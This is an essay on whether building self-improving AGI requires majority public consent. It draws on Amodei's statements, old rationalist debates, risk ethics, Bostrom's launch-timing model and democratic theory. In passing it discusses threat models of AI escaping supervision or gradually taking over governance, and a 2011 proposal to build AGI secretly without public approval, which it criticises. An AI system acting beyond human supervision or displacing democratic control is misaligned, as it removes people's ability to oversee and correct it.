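# Public consent and the building of self-improving artificial general intelligence

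## What is the dispute about?

The dispute is about who may decide to build self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with human-level ability across most intellectual tasks that can also improve its own design. A program that does AI research as well as its makers could write a better version of itself, and that version could write a better one still. Successive versions might quickly pass human ability, and the process might end in superintelligence, an AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. On the majority-approval view, nobody may build such a system unless most citizens approve. On the competent-minority view, the people with better knowledge and judgment should decide, whether or not most citizens approve.

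Parts of the self-improvement loop already exist. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its stock-market filing that every Claude model speeds up work on its successor, and that Claude produced more than 90% of the code added at the company in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that the company did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

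If such a system went wrong, the damage would extend beyond its builders. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10%, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. Amodei refuses to give a single number, because he thinks the risk depends on choices that companies and governments have yet to make. Less extreme outcomes would also affect many people besides the builders. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and that it might produce a century of medical progress in five or ten years. These predictions come from people who build and sell the technology, and some in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating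 the risks to help his business. But even a modest chance of such effects on people who never agreed to them is enough for the dispute to arise.

### Who decides now

A few companies mostly decide whether to build self-improving AGI. CBS News noted that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety, which left the companies largely to regulate themselves. The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act bans some applications, requires transparency from makers of general-purpose models and sets fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. But it does not require anyone to ask Europeans whether they want self-improving AGI to be built.

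In November 2025, Amodei told Anderson Cooper on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions (Fortune, 2025). When Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of the rival company OpenAI, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Bolt, 2026), a Townhall column that defends the arrangement, misdates the interview to November 2026.

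Amodei is less clear about what he wants in place of the present arrangement. In 2025 he asked for regulation. In a CBS interview in September 2026 he spoke of oversight by a combination of elected governments, "some kind of joint governance", which he thought would take years to set up. In November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Rejects AI Governance for Human Control*, he wanted decisions on automation spread across society, governments, companies and individuals. None of these proposals includes a public vote on whether to build AGI. The essay *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) criticises this omission, arguing that a legitimate democratic process would begin with the decision whether to build AGI at all, and that Amodei has already made that decision for everyone else.

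The complaint depends on the difference between consent and consultation. Public consent is approval by a public that can stop the project by withholding it. Consultation means asking people for their views while leaving the decision with someone else. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, describes two exercises of a kind now common in the industry. Meta, working with a Stanford laboratory, brought 1,500 people from six countries together to deliberate about chatbots and AI agents, and Anthropic gathered about 1,000 people to draft principles for its AI. Both were consultation, because participants discussed how a model should behave and the companies remained free to ignore their answers. The *Funny Conception* essay dismisses such input as little more than "market research", which is perhaps too harsh, since the companies never presented the exercises as referendums.

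Legitimacy is the moral right of a person or body to make a decision that binds others. Consent is only one thing that might confer it. Winning an election might too, and on the competent-minority view superior knowledge can. A company may have the money, staff and legal freedom to build self-improving AGI and still lack legitimacy. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) treats legitimacy as a matter of degree and sets out milestones for organisations that want to make their AI decisions more legitimate. Someone who holds the majority-approval view can welcome all such milestones and still say that the decision to build self-improving AGI requires consent.

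### The quarrel before the companies

People were arguing about this long before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. In May 2003, *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) attacked the design guidelines of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small research organisation that hoped to make advanced AI reliably benevolent. The institute had predicted that any rules from Congress would be "completely unworkable". It also thought regulation unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to get the problem right.

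Bill Hibbard replied that wealthy organisations would make the choice, not the researchers. Individuals might have the breakthrough ideas, he argued, but the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing billions of dollars, which only wealthy organisations own. These organisations would hire the researchers or buy their results, and a government might seize the results. They would then give their AIs their own values, which are profit for a corporation and political and military power for a government. Hibbard thought that only a strong public movement could force them to protect everyone's interests, by pushing elected governments to regulate AI and set up an agency to monitor its development.

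Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the institute, replied on a mailing list later that month in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Yudkowsky, 2003). In the passage that Hibbard kept on his website, Yudkowsky wrote that "Democracy has known bugs" and that those bugs would be fatal in an event like this one. He worried in particular that Congress cannot understand how little it knows, and that people who feel the voters behind them lack the humility the problem requires. Hibbard saw this as "contempt for the democratic process", and it reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He wrote that movements that claim to serve humanity while despising ordinary humans always bring misery once they get power.

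Hibbard feared builders who understand the technology and use it for themselves, while Yudkowsky feared well-meaning legislators who do not understand it. Both could be right, in which case neither group is safe to leave in charge. Hibbard asked only for regulation by an elected government, which is much less than the approval of most citizens for a particular project.

Yudkowsky (2007) returned to the subject in *Applause Lights*, which recounts his exchange with a speaker at that year's Singularity Summit who had called for democratic, multinational development of AI. Yudkowsky described two scenarios. In the first, a consortium of democratic republics develops the AI amid the usual politicking, with some interest groups unusually powerful and others cheated. In the second, rebel programmers build the AI in a basement and instruct it to poll everyone on Earth, handing out phones where necessary,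 and then do whatever the majority says. He asked which was more democratic and whether anyone would feel safe with either. The speaker offered the Human Genome Project as a model, but did not know how interest groups would resolve their conflicts in such a structure. Yudkowsky concluded that "democratic" had served as an applause light, a term used to prompt applause without proposing anything. He wrote that the substance of a democracy is the specific mechanism that resolves conflicts over policy.

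The speaker, the futurist Jamais Cascio, objected to the retelling in the comments under *Applause Lights*. He wrote that he had called both cases caricatures and then said that the problem was unsolved but important. Yudkowsky checked the recording and corrected one detail, noting that Cascio had brought up the Genome Project without prompting. Another commenter thought the demand for a mechanism was too strict, because a person can reasonably insist on some formal representation for every member and leave the details for later. That seems fair for a speech, but anyone who has to run the vote needs those details.

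The word has not become more precise since. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues list four things people mean by the phrase, including wider use of AI and wider participation in developing it. A country could have plenty of both without its citizens having any say over self-improving AGI. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley makes a complaint similar to Yudkowsky's about the now popular remark that AI is not happening "in a democratic way", though he shares the worry about concentrated power that often prompts it.

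### The dilemma of 2011

The clearest statement of the choice is a July 2011 post on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality, titled *Self-improving AGI: Is a confrontational or a secretive approach favorable?* Its author, a German with a background in psychology, admitted to being hardly able to code a website. The post drew few upvotes and much disagreement, so the author added a restatement of the argument in numbered steps.

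Step 0.0 is a choice between two views. Either democratic approval has value in itself, and the builders must obey public opinion, or it is only one possible means to the builders' goal, and experts may decide and exclude the public to some degree.

Steps 1.0 and 1.1 follow the first branch. The builders would have to inform people everywhere about every known aspect of AGI and persuade a majority of the worldwide public that it is a good idea. If the majority refused, the builders would have to wait until opinion changed or somebody else released an AGI without asking. The author thinks persuading a majority is impossible, because 4.5 billion people would have to become "champions of rationality", and puts the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees. The author allows one exception, a world where a sizable share of people already have powerful brain augmentations.

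Steps 2.0 to 2.2 cover the other case, in which the builders would go ahead without public consent. They then have no reason to let public opinion decide the matter, so it becomes an "instrumental concern", something to manage. The remaining question is how much to tell and to whom, and the author leans towards keeping quiet.

The argument is weakest where it moves from 1.1 to 2.0. The author rejects a democratic decision "for practical concerns", because people would never say yes. But if approval has value in itself, as the first branch supposes, a predicted refusal is a reason not to build. To justify building without consent, the author needs another premise, such as that somebody will build AGI anyway or that forgoing it would mean giving up too much. The author hints at the first of these in step 1.0 but never argues for it. Some commenters noticed that not building was an option. One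 listed "Don't build AGI" alongside building it publicly and building it secretly. Another doubted that the first AGI would improve itself explosively, but thought it could be really bad if it did and preferred to be cautious. The author also predicts that people will get no say in building AGI, just as they get none in weapons development, but this prediction doesn't settle whether they should have one.

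The fork is itself flawed, because someone can value voting only as a means and still want a vote if they trust builders even less than voters. Hibbard's case for public control runs roughly along these lines. Others can value democracy in itself without demanding a world referendum. A commenter suggested that each community send a few of its cleverest members to decide on its behalf. The author replied that choosing the cleverest would be elitism, and that elected delegates would be ordinary politicians, skilled at persuasion but no better informed than their voters.

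### Four questions under one name

Yudkowsky's demand for a mechanism also applies to the 2011 post. The post refers throughout to getting or not getting public consent, which conflates four questions that can have quite different answers.

The first issue is who decides. The numbered steps offer two candidates, the world's public and a circle of rational experts. Yet the author hopes for an international project backed by numerous nations, modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Governments would have to authorise and pay for that, but they are not among the candidates. The author wonders whether to educate politicians or keep them out for as long as possible, and never decides.

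The dispute is also about whose consent counts. The post refers to all citizens on the planet, but adds in brackets that the electorate might be only those "who we consider to meet the criteria of valid consent". Here "we" means the builders and their friends. If they set the criteria high enough, they can hold a majority vote among people who already agree with them, and the majority-approval view becomes the competent-minority view. National borders raise the same problem less obviously. A majority of Americans could approve a project in California while about 96% of the world's people had no vote, and the author expects other powers to object to an AGI built in America.

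The texts set different thresholds for how much of the public must agree. The original text mentions a "consensus within the public", one reply an "absolute majority" of all citizens, and another a global "50% +1 vote". Suppose that of 100 citizens 60 vote, 35 for the project and 25 against. The project wins a majority of the votes cast but falls well short of an absolute majority, because the 40 who didn't vote in effect count against it. A consensus would be even harder to reach, since 25 determined opponents might be enough to prevent it. Later appeals are no more exact. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence asks for "strong public buy-in" and gives no figure.

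What the vote covers may be the hardest of the four to pin down. The post refers in different places to a decision to "build and release" AGI, to postponing "development and/or release", and to a promise not to "unleash" it. Research, training and release are separate stages, and the timing of a vote matters more here than with most products. If the danger lies in a system that improves itself, it may begin during training or in the company's own tests, and a vote on release would come too late. A vote on research would come in time, but voters would have little to judge except other people's predictions. The stages also may not stay separate. When each version of Claude speeds up work on the next, self-improvement happens gradually, and there is no obvious day to hold the vote. Amodei said in November 2026 that "we may want limits" on AI building its own successors, but he did not say where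 the line should fall, which a ballot would have to specify.

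## Are people owed a say before others put them at risk?

A common argument for the majority-approval view is that the builders of self-improving AGI are gambling with other people's lives. The first premise is that building such a system exposes everyone to a risk of death, or of living under machines that nobody can control. The second is that it wrongs people to expose them to a grave risk without their agreement. The conclusion is that the builders need people's agreement before they start.

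Tristan Harris, who campaigned against social media before he turned to AI, often makes this argument. In a February 2026 column for the South African news site Daily Maverick, Steven Boykey Sidley quoted him as saying that six people were determining the future of eight billion without their consent. Harris also said that the heads of the top AI companies believe there is a 20% chance that all of humanity will be wiped out, and asked whether anyone had consulted the eight billion. The 20% is Harris's account of what these people will say if asked, but it falls within the range of roughly 10% to 25% that Amodei has discussed in public. Sidley agrees with Harris and wants a vote, though he admits he has no idea what the question on the ballot would be.

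*Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports that prominent researchers consider developing superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent "an impermissible imposition". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is among those who call the project an experiment on people who never agreed to take part. In 2023 he and Tam Hunt wrote an article calling building superintelligence riskier than Russian roulette.

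Anyone who thinks the danger is negligible will reject the first premise. The second is an ethical claim, and philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about which risks need consent.

### Revolvers and toasters

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, begins with a case in which someone puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping man's head and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire and the man never finds out. He is unharmed, but the shooter seems to have violated his rights. A bystander could have used force to prevent it, the state could punish it, and no amount of fun for the shooter would justify it. If that is right, the builders of AGI could wrong everyone by putting them at risk, even if AGI turns out well.

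Even making toast puts the neighbours at risk, since a toaster can start a fire that kills them. Smith puts the chance at one in billions, and nobody thinks the neighbours have a right to forbid it. If people have a right only against risks above some threshold, making toast is allowed, but so are some acts that seem plainly wrong. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000. Someone picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, then points the gun at a sleeping person and pulls the trigger once. The sleeper's chance of dying is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold.

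A threshold also gives people a reason to spread a risk. A man who dumps poison in a pond gives his one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river instead, a million people downstream each face a one-in-a-million chance. That may fall below the threshold, even though the chance that somebody is harmed has risen to nearly two in three.

I don't need these puzzles to be solved to see how AGI compares, because they concern tiny risks to each individual.

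Extinction would kill everyone, so a 10% chance of extinction is a 10% chance of death for each person, the same as one round of Russian roulette with a ten-chamber revolver. A risk threshold high enough to permit that without consent would permit almost anything. The builders can still argue that the true figure is tiny, but then they are disputing the first premise.

McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, accepts that some risks need consent and others don't. Smith reports him as holding that every imposed risk infringes somebody's right, even the risk from using a toaster. But a person may infringe a right when the reasons are strong enough, as when someone who suddenly falls ill takes another person's medicine to survive. The builders of self-improving AGI could use this argument to justify the risk they impose, because curing every disease is a much better reason than wanting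 toast. Smith objects that a right counts for very little if wanting toast is enough to outweigh it.

Smith's own proposal distinguishes how probable a harm is from how normal it would be. A house fire started by a toaster is abnormal, roughly because the toaster has malfunctioned, whereas a revolver that fires has worked as designed. It is unclear which case AGI resembles. If ordinary training tends to produce systems with unwanted goals, a catastrophe would not require unusual bad luck.

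In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a libertarian work on rights and the state, Robert Nozick asks why we should not prohibit every act that crosses another person's boundaries without prior consent. His answer is that consent is sometimes impossible or far too expensive to get. Nobody may know who the victim will be, or the victim may be in a monastery under a vow of silence. In such cases he would allow some acts if whoever does them pays compensation afterwards, but not acts that people would fear even with payment guaranteed. For example, a man who hears that someone may break his arm next month will be afraid even if he knows he would get $2,000 for it.

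Building AGI does badly on this test. The dead cannot accept compensation, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay it. The possible victims are also easy to identify, because everyone is at risk. Asking everyone would be expensive, but most people would refuse, according to the 2011 LessWrong post, and Nozick's exception does not allow leaving people out simply because they would refuse. Nozick adds that a low enough probability of harm may dissipate the fear, so the size of the risk also matters.

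### A gamble in everyone's interest

Contractualism, the moral theory of T. M. Scanlon, offers the builders a better defence. It holds that an action is right if one can justify it to everyone it affects, which need not involve asking them. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes how the philosopher Johann Frick applies this to risk. In his example, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand will die.

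Frick favours the second, riskier vaccine. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, its expected value for each child is 9.99, against 8 for the first. Afterwards one could tell every family, including the bereaved, that it had been the best choice for their child at the time. Scanlon originally judged such policies by their outcomes. By that standard, the first vaccine is better, because with the second some child will die who could have lived with a paralysed leg. He later changed his position and credited Frick.

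Rüger thinks Frick's approach goes wrong when nobody knows who the victim is. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and demands a choice between two shootings. In one, the villain shoots the hostage behind ordinary glass, who will die. In the other, the villain shoots at the remaining 25, whose heavy glass will stop the bullets but leave them disfigured, at 9.5 on the scale. If everyone can see that a woman named Zeta is behind the ordinary glass, Frick's theory rules out killing her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a one-in-26 chance of being the victim. The killing then has an expected value of about 9.62 for each hostage, against 9.52 for the disfigurement, so the theory permits the killing. Rüger cannot see why opaque boxes should make that difference, and he seems to be right.

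Even if Frick is right, his theory would not justify building AGI merely because the total expected benefits exceed the total expected harms. The builders could tell everyone that the gamble was in their interest only if that was true of each of 8.2 billion people, including healthy twenty-year-olds. Scanlon's earlier approach is not much help to either side, because people will die whether or not anyone builds AGI.

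### One refusal in eight billion

If the second premise means that each person must agree, a single refusal would stop the project. The same rule would stop driving, since every driver endangers pedestrians and some pedestrian would surely object. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways to avoid this result. One is to set a threshold below which risks violate no right. The other is to accept that rights are not absolute and require compensation whenever someone infringes them. Endörfer, who writes about contractualism and compensation, also expects payment to be important in justifying risky activities with large benefits.

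Both remedies suit driving reasonably well. The risk from any one journey is small, insurers pay for many of the injuries, and most of the people at risk use the roads themselves. Neither remedy suits a 10% chance of extinction, so someone can consistently demand consent for AGI and still drive to work. This explains why driving can be allowed without everyone's consent, but one determined objector could still block AGI forever, even if everyone else on Earth wanted it.

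Supporters of the majority-approval view avoid the veto by asking only for most people's agreement. However, a majority cannot consent on behalf of the people who voted no. If 51% of 8.2 billion people approved, about 4 billion would face the risk after refusing it. The comparison with experiments makes this problem worse, since a doctor may not enrol a whole ward in a drug trial because most of the patients agreed. Smith's sleeper likewise has just as strong a complaint if his neighbours voted for the shooting. The argument from risk therefore gives every individual a veto, which is more than most of its supporters want. To justify a majority vote instead, they need a separate argument for why most people may decide for the rest.

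Using AI products does not amount to consent to the building of self-improving AGI, although some defenders of the companies claim it does. ChatGPT gained 100 million users within about two months of its release, and many of them liked it, but consent requires some understanding of what one is agreeing to. A person who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet has not agreed to the construction of a system beyond human control. Some people also use AI because their employer expects it or because they fear falling behind colleagues who use it.

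Using AI can hardly count as accepting the risk of building self-improving AI, because people cannot avoid that risk by refusing to use AI. Someone who cancels a subscription faces the same risk the next day, and so does someone who has never been online. Subscribers do help to pay for the research, which may give them some responsibility for it, but they cannot consent for anyone else.

### The deaths that come from waiting

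The argument from risk has so far treated not building as the safe option, but Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who introduced many readers to the dangers of superintelligence, denies that it is in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, without having agreed to it, and he thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares the choice to that of a heart patient deciding between a dangerous operation and a disease that will otherwise kill them.

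His simplest model compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. The average person has about 40 years left without it. He assumes that if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone, people would have the yearly death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

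The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success raised average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. At a risk of 10%, success must add at least four and a half years to average remaining life for the gamble to increase life expectancy.

The surgical comparison is also awkward for anyone who wants to build AGI without asking. Surgeons ask first, and a competent patient may refuse an operation even when the surgeon is sure that refusing is a mistake. Building AGI would be a single decision affecting 8.2 billion people, some eager and some horrified. Bostrom gives them a reason to want it, but he does not say who may give consent.

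Counting deaths instead of years gives a less lopsided result. A 10% chance of extinction, the bottom of Hubinger's range, means 820 million expected deaths in a population of 8.2 billion, about as many as occur from all causes in 13 years. The table compares building now with waiting five years for safer methods, assuming that a successful AGI would end all deaths immediately and that the population stays the same during the wait.

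| Choice | Deaths during the wait | Expected deaths from AI | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Build now at 10% risk | 0 | 820 million | 820 million |
| Wait five years, risk falls to 8% | 310 million | 656 million | 966 million |
| Wait five years, risk falls to 5% | 310 million | 410 million | 720 million |

Waiting saves lives if the risk falls by more than about 0.76 percentage points a year. If it falls more slowly, waiting leads to more deaths, and if safety research achieves nothing, no reduction in risk offsets the deaths during the delay. The assumption that AGI would end all deaths matters just as much. If AGI could prevent only half of them, 155 million people it could have saved would die during a five-year wait. If the risk fell to 8% in that time, total expected deaths would be 811 million, slightly fewer than from building now.

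Bostrom's own timing model favors an earlier launch, partly because of a simplification. In its basic form, the best time to launch is once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before AGI, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at one in 40 and m₁ at one in 1,400. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6%. A 10% risk is already below that, so under the model it is best to launch at once.

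But a yearly death rate of one in 40 would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. That rate comes from treating everyone as equally likely to die in any year, when most people with 40 years left will not die soon. With the actual rate of about 0.76%, the same formula gives 6%, and the best choice at a 10% risk is to wait nearly five years. In many of Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best choice also includes a pause of months or a few years once AGI exists but before its general release, because researchers could then study the real system.

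All these figures leave out people not yet born. Suppose that another 100 billion people will live if humanity survives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point then saves a billion expected future lives, which equals 16 years of ordinary deaths. Bostrom deliberately considers only people alive today in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and he warns in the forum version that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. The paper does not endorse any particular policy. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, nevertheless summarised it in *Import AI 445* under a heading that included the words "we should go for it".

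Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. This is a reason not to leave the decision to the builders, who might judge the gamble by what it offers them.

The comparison of deaths also assumes that a death from AI and a death from cancer count equally against a decision. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* notes that utilitarianism draws no moral distinction between exposing oneself to a danger and exposing someone else to it. Most people do draw one. A company that builds a lethal AGI kills people, whereas a company that declines to build AGI does not cause anyone's cancer. This is a good defense of a company that holds back, but a weaker one of a public that forbids others to build, because voters would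 be keeping a possible cure from patients who want it.

Those patients and everyone else may have opposite interests. A healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country has a 0.05% to 0.08% chance of dying each year, so even a small yearly fall in the risk from AI is worth waiting for. Someone with a year to live will get no benefit if the project waits two years. No launch date is best for both of them, so the builders cannot use Frick's defence and tell each person that they chose what was best for that person. Bostrom worries that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they may keep postponing the launch. The same could happen with a public vote, since most voters at any given time are not about to die.

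## Would a majority vote make the decision legitimate?

Under the argument from risk, every individual has a veto, so supporters of the majority-approval view still need to give those who lose a vote on self-improving AGI a reason to accept the result. In the research survey *Majority Rule*, Novak (2014) argues that scholars have paid too little attention to why minorities comply with majority decisions.

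John Locke argued in 1690 that whoever consents to join a political society also consents to majority rule, since a society has to move one way and must go where the greater force carries it. Most people never agreed to join the state that governs them, but Locke counted enjoying its benefits as agreement. Estlund (2007) replies in *Democratic Authority* that the point of requiring consent is to let people choose whether to be under an authority, so nobody can consent without realising it. Later accounts therefore try to explain how a vote can bind people who never agreed to it.

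### An equal say

The philosophers Peter Singer and Jeremy Waldron argue that when people disagree about how to run their society, anyone who insists on their own way in effect claims to be a dictator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, they see democracy as a fair compromise between these claims because everyone gives up theirs in return for an equal say. On this account, a company that builds self-improving AGI without asking claims a dictator's power over everyone's future, and so does a lone objector who would stop the project against everyone else's wishes. The argument therefore supports a majority vote rather than a veto for each person.

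Thomas Christiano adds, in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), that people must be able to see that their society treats them as equals. He calls this public equality. People disagree about justice and misjudge one another's interests, so even a ruler who sincerely weighed everyone's interests equally could not prove it to them. But anyone can see that each person has one vote. It follows that someone who loses the vote on AGI and then sabotages a data centre claims a greater say than other citizens, and so does a company that loses and builds AGI anyway.

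Christiano thinks democracy is especially suitable where people have roughly equal stakes. His clearest case is a "common world", in which nearly all of each person's basic interests depend on nearly all of everyone else's. People have similar stakes in the danger from AGI, since it could kill everyone, but their stakes in the benefits are less equal, because the dying have the most to gain from an early launch.

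But equality cannot be the whole explanation. Estlund points out that a coin toss is equal too, since no one has any chance of changing the outcome, and it costs far less than an election. Hardly anyone would accept a coin toss on whether to build AGI. People seem to want a vote partly because they expect voters to think about the question.

### Reasons that others can accept

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, as Rost explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). He also held that those who use this power must justify it with reasons that all citizens can follow. Curing disease would be an acceptable reason to build AGI, and fear of extinction would be an acceptable reason to refuse. A duty to create humanity's successors would not be acceptable, because it depends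 on a view of our place in the universe that many reasonable people reject. Rawls's requirement rules out some arguments but does not settle the vote, since both sides have acceptable reasons and disagree about their weight.

Rawls's test applies to the constitution and not to each law, so people can endorse the system and still have to accept laws they voted against. It is doubtful whether a decision to build AGI counts as an ordinary law. If a superintelligence might take over the work of government, approving it is closer to amending the constitution than to passing a budget.

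Rawls's theory may not even support giving everyone an equal vote here. He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it, and he thought they would insist on democracy. Porter and Gibbons argue in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that such people would care greatly about avoiding human extinction, and that democracy may not always minimise the risk of it. If so, people in that position would have reason to reject equal political rights as a requirement of justice.

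Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls inferring such a right from expertise the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that even if the pope knows God's will, that knowledge does not entitle anyone to force atheists to live by Catholic doctrine.

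He proposes instead that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. A qualified point of view can still be mistaken, as the atheists' would be in his example. He disqualifies the crazy and the vicious, such as people who believe that their race has a right to rule others, and leaves open who else is disqualified. Suppose Anthropic's researchers are the best judges of whether to build AGI. A citizen who suspects that their shares in the company have affected their judgement is neither crazy nor vicious, so her doubt, even if unfounded, is enough to defeat their claim to decide for her.

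The open list is a weakness because a group of builders could disqualify everyone who falls short of its own standard of rationality, much as the 2011 LessWrong post proposed to do with its criteria for valid consent. Other philosophers have questioned the requirement itself. Estlund's *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011) notes that David Copp called one of the requirement's key features a "stipulation" and that Gerald Gaus found the argument for it "very modest".

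Rejecting rule by experts does not by itself give a vote authority, so Estlund draws an analogy with jury trials. A jailer must not release a convict he privately thinks innocent, partly because trials, with their evidence and cross-examination, tend to reach the right verdict. Democratic decisions likewise bind people, even when they are wrong, because democratic procedure is more likely to be right than chance or any other procedure acceptable to all qualified points of view. It need not be more reliable than experts. But if voters were no more likely than a coin toss to decide correctly about AGI, their decision would have no authority on this theory.

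Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, also explains how such a procedure can bind people who never agreed to it. He argues that it would be wrong to refuse consent to a good jury system, and that people who wrongly refuse have the same duty to obey as if they had agreed. He finds this plausible for authority but not for coercion or "other invasive actions". A vote against building AGI gives companies a duty to stop, which fits his argument, but a vote in favour exposes the losers to a risk of death, which looks much more like an invasive action. His argument therefore gives more support to a public's power to forbid AGI than to its power to permit it.

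### Whether to build it at all

In *AGI and Democracy* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, argue that democracies should decide whether to pursue AGI. They say public debate has focused on guardrails, meaning rules that make AI development less harmful. Focusing on guardrails means assuming that somebody will build AGI. Lazar and Pascal want the public to decide first whether anybody should, because AGI could disrupt economies, politics and culture more than any earlier innovation, and because a few people at a few companies are now making that choice for everyone. They deny that AGI is inevitable and cite human cloning as a technology whose development societies have slowed or stopped.

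Lazar and Pascal think public approval at the start would not be enough. Building AGI involves many later choices, such as which data to train on, where the public interest will conflict with investors' returns. A company that invites public input still decides which questions to ask. They expect financial interests to prevail in these conflicts whatever a company's legal structure, and they cite the crisis at OpenAI in 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned within days. They propose strong democratic oversight and a publicly funded alternative to the private laboratories.

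Lazar and Pascal's claim that the present arrangement is "self-evidently undemocratic" needs more argument. Companies introduced smartphones and social networks without a vote, and democracies generally let people invent things first and regulate them later. An elected legislature that could ban AGI and does not has arguably made a decision too, though Lazar and Pascal would call it a decision by default. The size of the expected change is a better reason to call the arrangement undemocratic than the lack of a vote. They also accept that people may govern through representatives, so a legislature could give the approval they want even if most citizens opposed building AGI, which would not satisfy the majority-approval view.

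*The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason for public control: society as a whole produced the data that AI systems learn from. This could justify a share in the profits or a say in how companies use the data. It is less clear that writing some of the training text entitles anyone to decide whether humanity should run the risk.

Lazar and Pascal also worry about what could happen even if AGI is safe and obedient. A system that is better than people at most cognitive tasks would probably be better at governing too. Clubs, workplaces and public agencies would be tempted to let it apply their rules, then write them, and eventually choose their priorities. People could keep the power to overrule it but stop using that power, as human supervisors of automated systems often do. Democracy might then end, perhaps permanently, even if the system never rebelled.

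### A vote that may be the last

People who lose a vote can usually try to reverse the result later. Someone who thinks a tax is unjust can campaign to repeal it, and Estlund thinks they should pay it in the meantime, provided the public heard their objections and the tax leaves them enough for a decent life. But people who vote against AGI and then die because of it can't campaign to reverse the decision.

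A vote to approve AGI may therefore be permanent, while a public that refuses it in 2027 can still approve it in 2030. Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union had a milder form of the same problem. A simple majority was enough for either result, even though a vote to leave was very hard to undo and a vote to remain would have allowed another referendum later. Refusing AGI also has effects that no later vote can reverse, because some people will die while they wait for it.

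One remedy is to require a supermajority. Amending the United States Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums* (2023) notes that countries use many different thresholds in referendums. The usual objection is that a supermajority rule favours the status quo, and only simple majority rule is neutral between the options. Gaus nevertheless prefers supermajorities because he thinks a government must justify its use of force to everyone. Ganghof (2012) replies that this preference depends on disputable interpretations of liberal principles. The case for abandoning neutrality is stronger with AGI than with ordinary laws, because building AGI might end all later votes.

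But a supermajority rule needs a default, and the choice of default can decide the result. Suppose 60% of voters oppose AGI and 40% support it. The project stops if building requires two-thirds approval, but it goes ahead against the wishes of most voters if a ban requires two-thirds approval. Companies are already working on self-improving systems, so they could claim that a ban is the change that needs a supermajority. But to protect the losing side from an irreversible outcome, the supermajority requirement has to apply to permission to build.

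A high threshold can also make supporters less patient. Voters who would rather wait for better safety evidence may vote yes today because they fear that support will never reach two-thirds again.

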